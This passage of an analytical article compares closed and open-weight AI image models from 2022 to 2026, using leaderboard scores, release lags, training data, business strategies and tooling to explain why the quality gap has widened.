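Investors have preferred this arrangement to Stability AI's. Black Forest Labs has raised more than $450 million and was valued at $3.25 billion in December 2025, according to movetheneedle.news' *Black Forest Labs widens access to AI image generation* (2026). Companies building on its models include Adobe, Canva, Meta and Microsoft. The researchers who had given away the most successful open image model built a more stable business by selling their best models and publishing the second best.

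### The ranking in late 2026

The September 2026 leaderboard scores old and new models on one scale, so it can also show how the gap has changed. The table compares the highest-scoring closed and open-weight models available at each date. The last column applies the Elo formula to the difference between their scores.

| Date | Best closed model | Best open-weight model | Gap | Votes expected for the closed model |
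|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2022 | DALL-E 2, 542 | Stable Diffusion 2.1, 548 | −6 | 49% |
| End of 2023 | Midjourney v6, 874 | Stable Diffusion XL, 677 | 197 | 76% |
| End of 2024 | Google's Imagen 3, 915 | FLUX.1 [dev], 841 | 74 | 60% |
| End of 2025 | GPT Image 1.5, 1,105 | FLUX.2 [dev], 1,000 | 105 | 65% |
| September 2026 | GPT Image 2.5, 1,195 | Qwen-Image-2.1, 1,035 | 160 | 72% |

Sernau's precedent was reasonable when he wrote the memo, because Stable Diffusion had caught up with DALL-E 2. However, the list leaves out Midjourney's early versions, which makes Stable Diffusion look stronger. Four months after the memo leaked, OpenAI released DALL-E 3, which scores 776 to Stable Diffusion XL's 677. After that, open models came closest with FLUX.1 in 2024, but the gap has since more than doubled.

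The definition of lag used for language models gives similar results. Alibaba released Qwen-Image-2.1 in September 2026. The first closed model on the list to score at least as high was Google's Nano Banana Pro, from November 2025, so the lag at release was ten months. The lag was eight months for FLUX.1 [dev] and seven for FLUX.2 [dev]. The list gives only the month of each release, so each figure could be off by a few weeks.

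The open-weight lead changed hands repeatedly that autumn. On 12 November, MiniMax's H3-Image ranked first among open-weight models for both generating and editing images, according to the Chinese technology site 爱范儿's *MiniMax H3-Image 发布后，登顶AA文生图、图像编辑开放权重双榜* (2026). Two weeks later Ant Group, the Chinese payments company, published Ming-Image-0.2-Design, a model for posters and web layouts. Faisal (2026) reports in *Ant Group Open-Sources Ming-Image-0.2-Design* that it took the open-weight lead with 1,095 points and ranked 24th overall, about 169 points behind the best closed model.

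Faisal adds that open models had trailed by a far wider margin a year earlier and that the field was "compressing fast". The September list contradicts this, since among models released by September 2025, the best closed model, ByteDance's Seedream 4.0, leads the best open-weight model, Tencent's HunyuanImage 3.0, by only 84 points. A separate ranking, LMArena's *Text-to-Image Arena* (2025), also had a gap of about 112 points between OpenAI and Tencent that December.

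Small changes between versions of a ranking mean little, though. Artificial Analysis had OpenAI's GPT Image 2 ahead of NVIDIA's open Cosmos3 by 109 points in mid-2026 and by 178 points in September. The gaps of 160 points in September and 169 in November are therefore best treated as the same.

### Wider than for language models

The gap is probably wider for images than for language. Ten months is longer than any release-day lag Raschka measured for leading open-weight language models, and slightly longer than the three to nine months that the various tests support.

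Preference votes show the same pattern. In the last week of November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led Arena's text ranking with 1,527 points, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 was the top Chinese model with 1,488, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026). That 39-point gap implies that voters would prefer the closed model 56% of the time, compared with 72% for images. The site warns against comparing scores across rankings, and part of the difference may be that people can't easily tell two good written answers apart. In Arena's ranking for building web pages, where voters can see the result, Claude Fable 5.2 led Kimi K3.1 Pro by 139 points, which implies 69% of votes, nearly as high as for images.

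One cause of the wider gap is that image generators now depend on large language models. Stable Diffusion's text network could process only 77 tokens and was trained to match captions with pictures, so the generator often gave colours and positions to the wrong objects. OpenAI's and Google's image models belong to the GPT and Gemini families (Nano Banana Pro's formal name is Gemini 3 Pro Image). Independent image developers have to use someone else's language model. Black Forest Labs, for example, used Mistral Small, which was well behind the frontier, to process prompts for FLUX.2.

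Some open developers have tried processing text and pixels in a single network. 快科技's *仅次于OpenAI！智象未来图像生成模型评分位列全球第二* (2026) describes this design at HiDream, a Chinese company. HiDream's open model topped the open-weight ranking in May 2026. About two weeks later the company released a stronger version for paying customers, which at first ranked second in the world but had fallen to 28th by September, so a combined design evidently isn't enough by itself to keep a model near the top.

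Data has also become harder for volunteers to supply. In December 2023, Stanford researchers found links to images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B. LAION withdrew the collection and published a cleaned version in August 2024. By then, artists and the photo agency Getty Images were suing companies that had trained on images collected from the web. OpenAI had meanwhile improved DALL-E 3, mainly by having a model write long, accurate captions for its training pictures, because web captions are often useless. Companies with popular products also see which pictures their customers keep.

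Black Forest Labs has raised $450 million in total, which would cover about five days of OpenAI's 2025 costs. OpenAI spends only a small part of its money on images, but its image models benefit from the language models that the rest pays for.

Much of the remaining gap exists because companies withhold their best models. Alibaba has sold Qwen-Image-3.0-Pro, which scores 1,088, since July 2026 without publishing its weights. If it had published them, the September gap would have been 107 points instead of 160. About a third of the gap therefore came from one company's decision, which better methods among open developers would not have changed.

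### Tools and variety against quality

A ranking based on plain prompts doesn't reflect much of what people do with open models, because voters compare the base models without the style files, sketches and merged variants that users add. A designer who needs the same cartoon fox in 40 poses may get better results from a weaker model trained on images of that fox.

*Best AI Image Models 2026* (Rebules, 2026) describes a test of leading models by thirteen professionals for Everypixel, a company that sells AI image tools. They preferred GPT Image 2 for precise commercial work and the open FLUX.2 Klein for trying out ideas quickly. Everypixel benefits from the conclusion that customers need several models, but it is plausible that different models suit different jobs.

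Open models have also stayed small enough for home use. Qwen-Image-2.1 has 7 billion weights and makes a picture in under 30 seconds on an NVIDIA RTX 3090, a gaming card from 2020, according to Martindale's *Alibaba claims new Qwen Image 2.1 AI model beats Google Nano Banana* (2026). Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) reports that its model has 5.6 billion weights and that a compressed version runs on cards with 8 gigabytes of memory. That is less memory than Stable Diffusion needed in 2022.

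In the company's own tests, the new Klein ranked first among open-weight models, 91 points above the 9-billion-weight version of FLUX.2 Klein. Adding 91 to the older model's public score gives 1,032, which would put the new one about level with Qwen-Image-2.1. A thousand pictures cost from $9 through the company's service, compared with about $211 for OpenAI's best model.

Companies that publish weights now plan for the community's tools. Klein, from Black Forest Labs, worked with ComfyUI and LoRA training software on the day it came out, so users didn't have to wait months as they had in 2022. The company gets many users who know its models and may later pay for the stronger ones.

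The advantage in tools has shrunk, however, because companies have built many of the same functions into their models. Klein accepts up to ten reference pictures and lets users mark where each object should go. A customer of a closed service can now get a particular pose or layout by describing it or uploading a picture, which would have required ControlNet in 2023. Open models' advantage in variety should last longer, because they can make images that closed services refuse to make, including harmless imitations of a style and sexual images of real people who never consented.

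Image quality still depends on who trains the base model, and volunteers no longer train competitive ones. Every open-weight model in the top 100 of Artificial Analysis' September list comes from a company. The highest-ranked open-weight model not made by a company is Lumina Image v2, from the research group OpenGVLab. It ranks 145th of 165 with 781 points, about the same score as DALL-E 3, which came out 16 months earlier.
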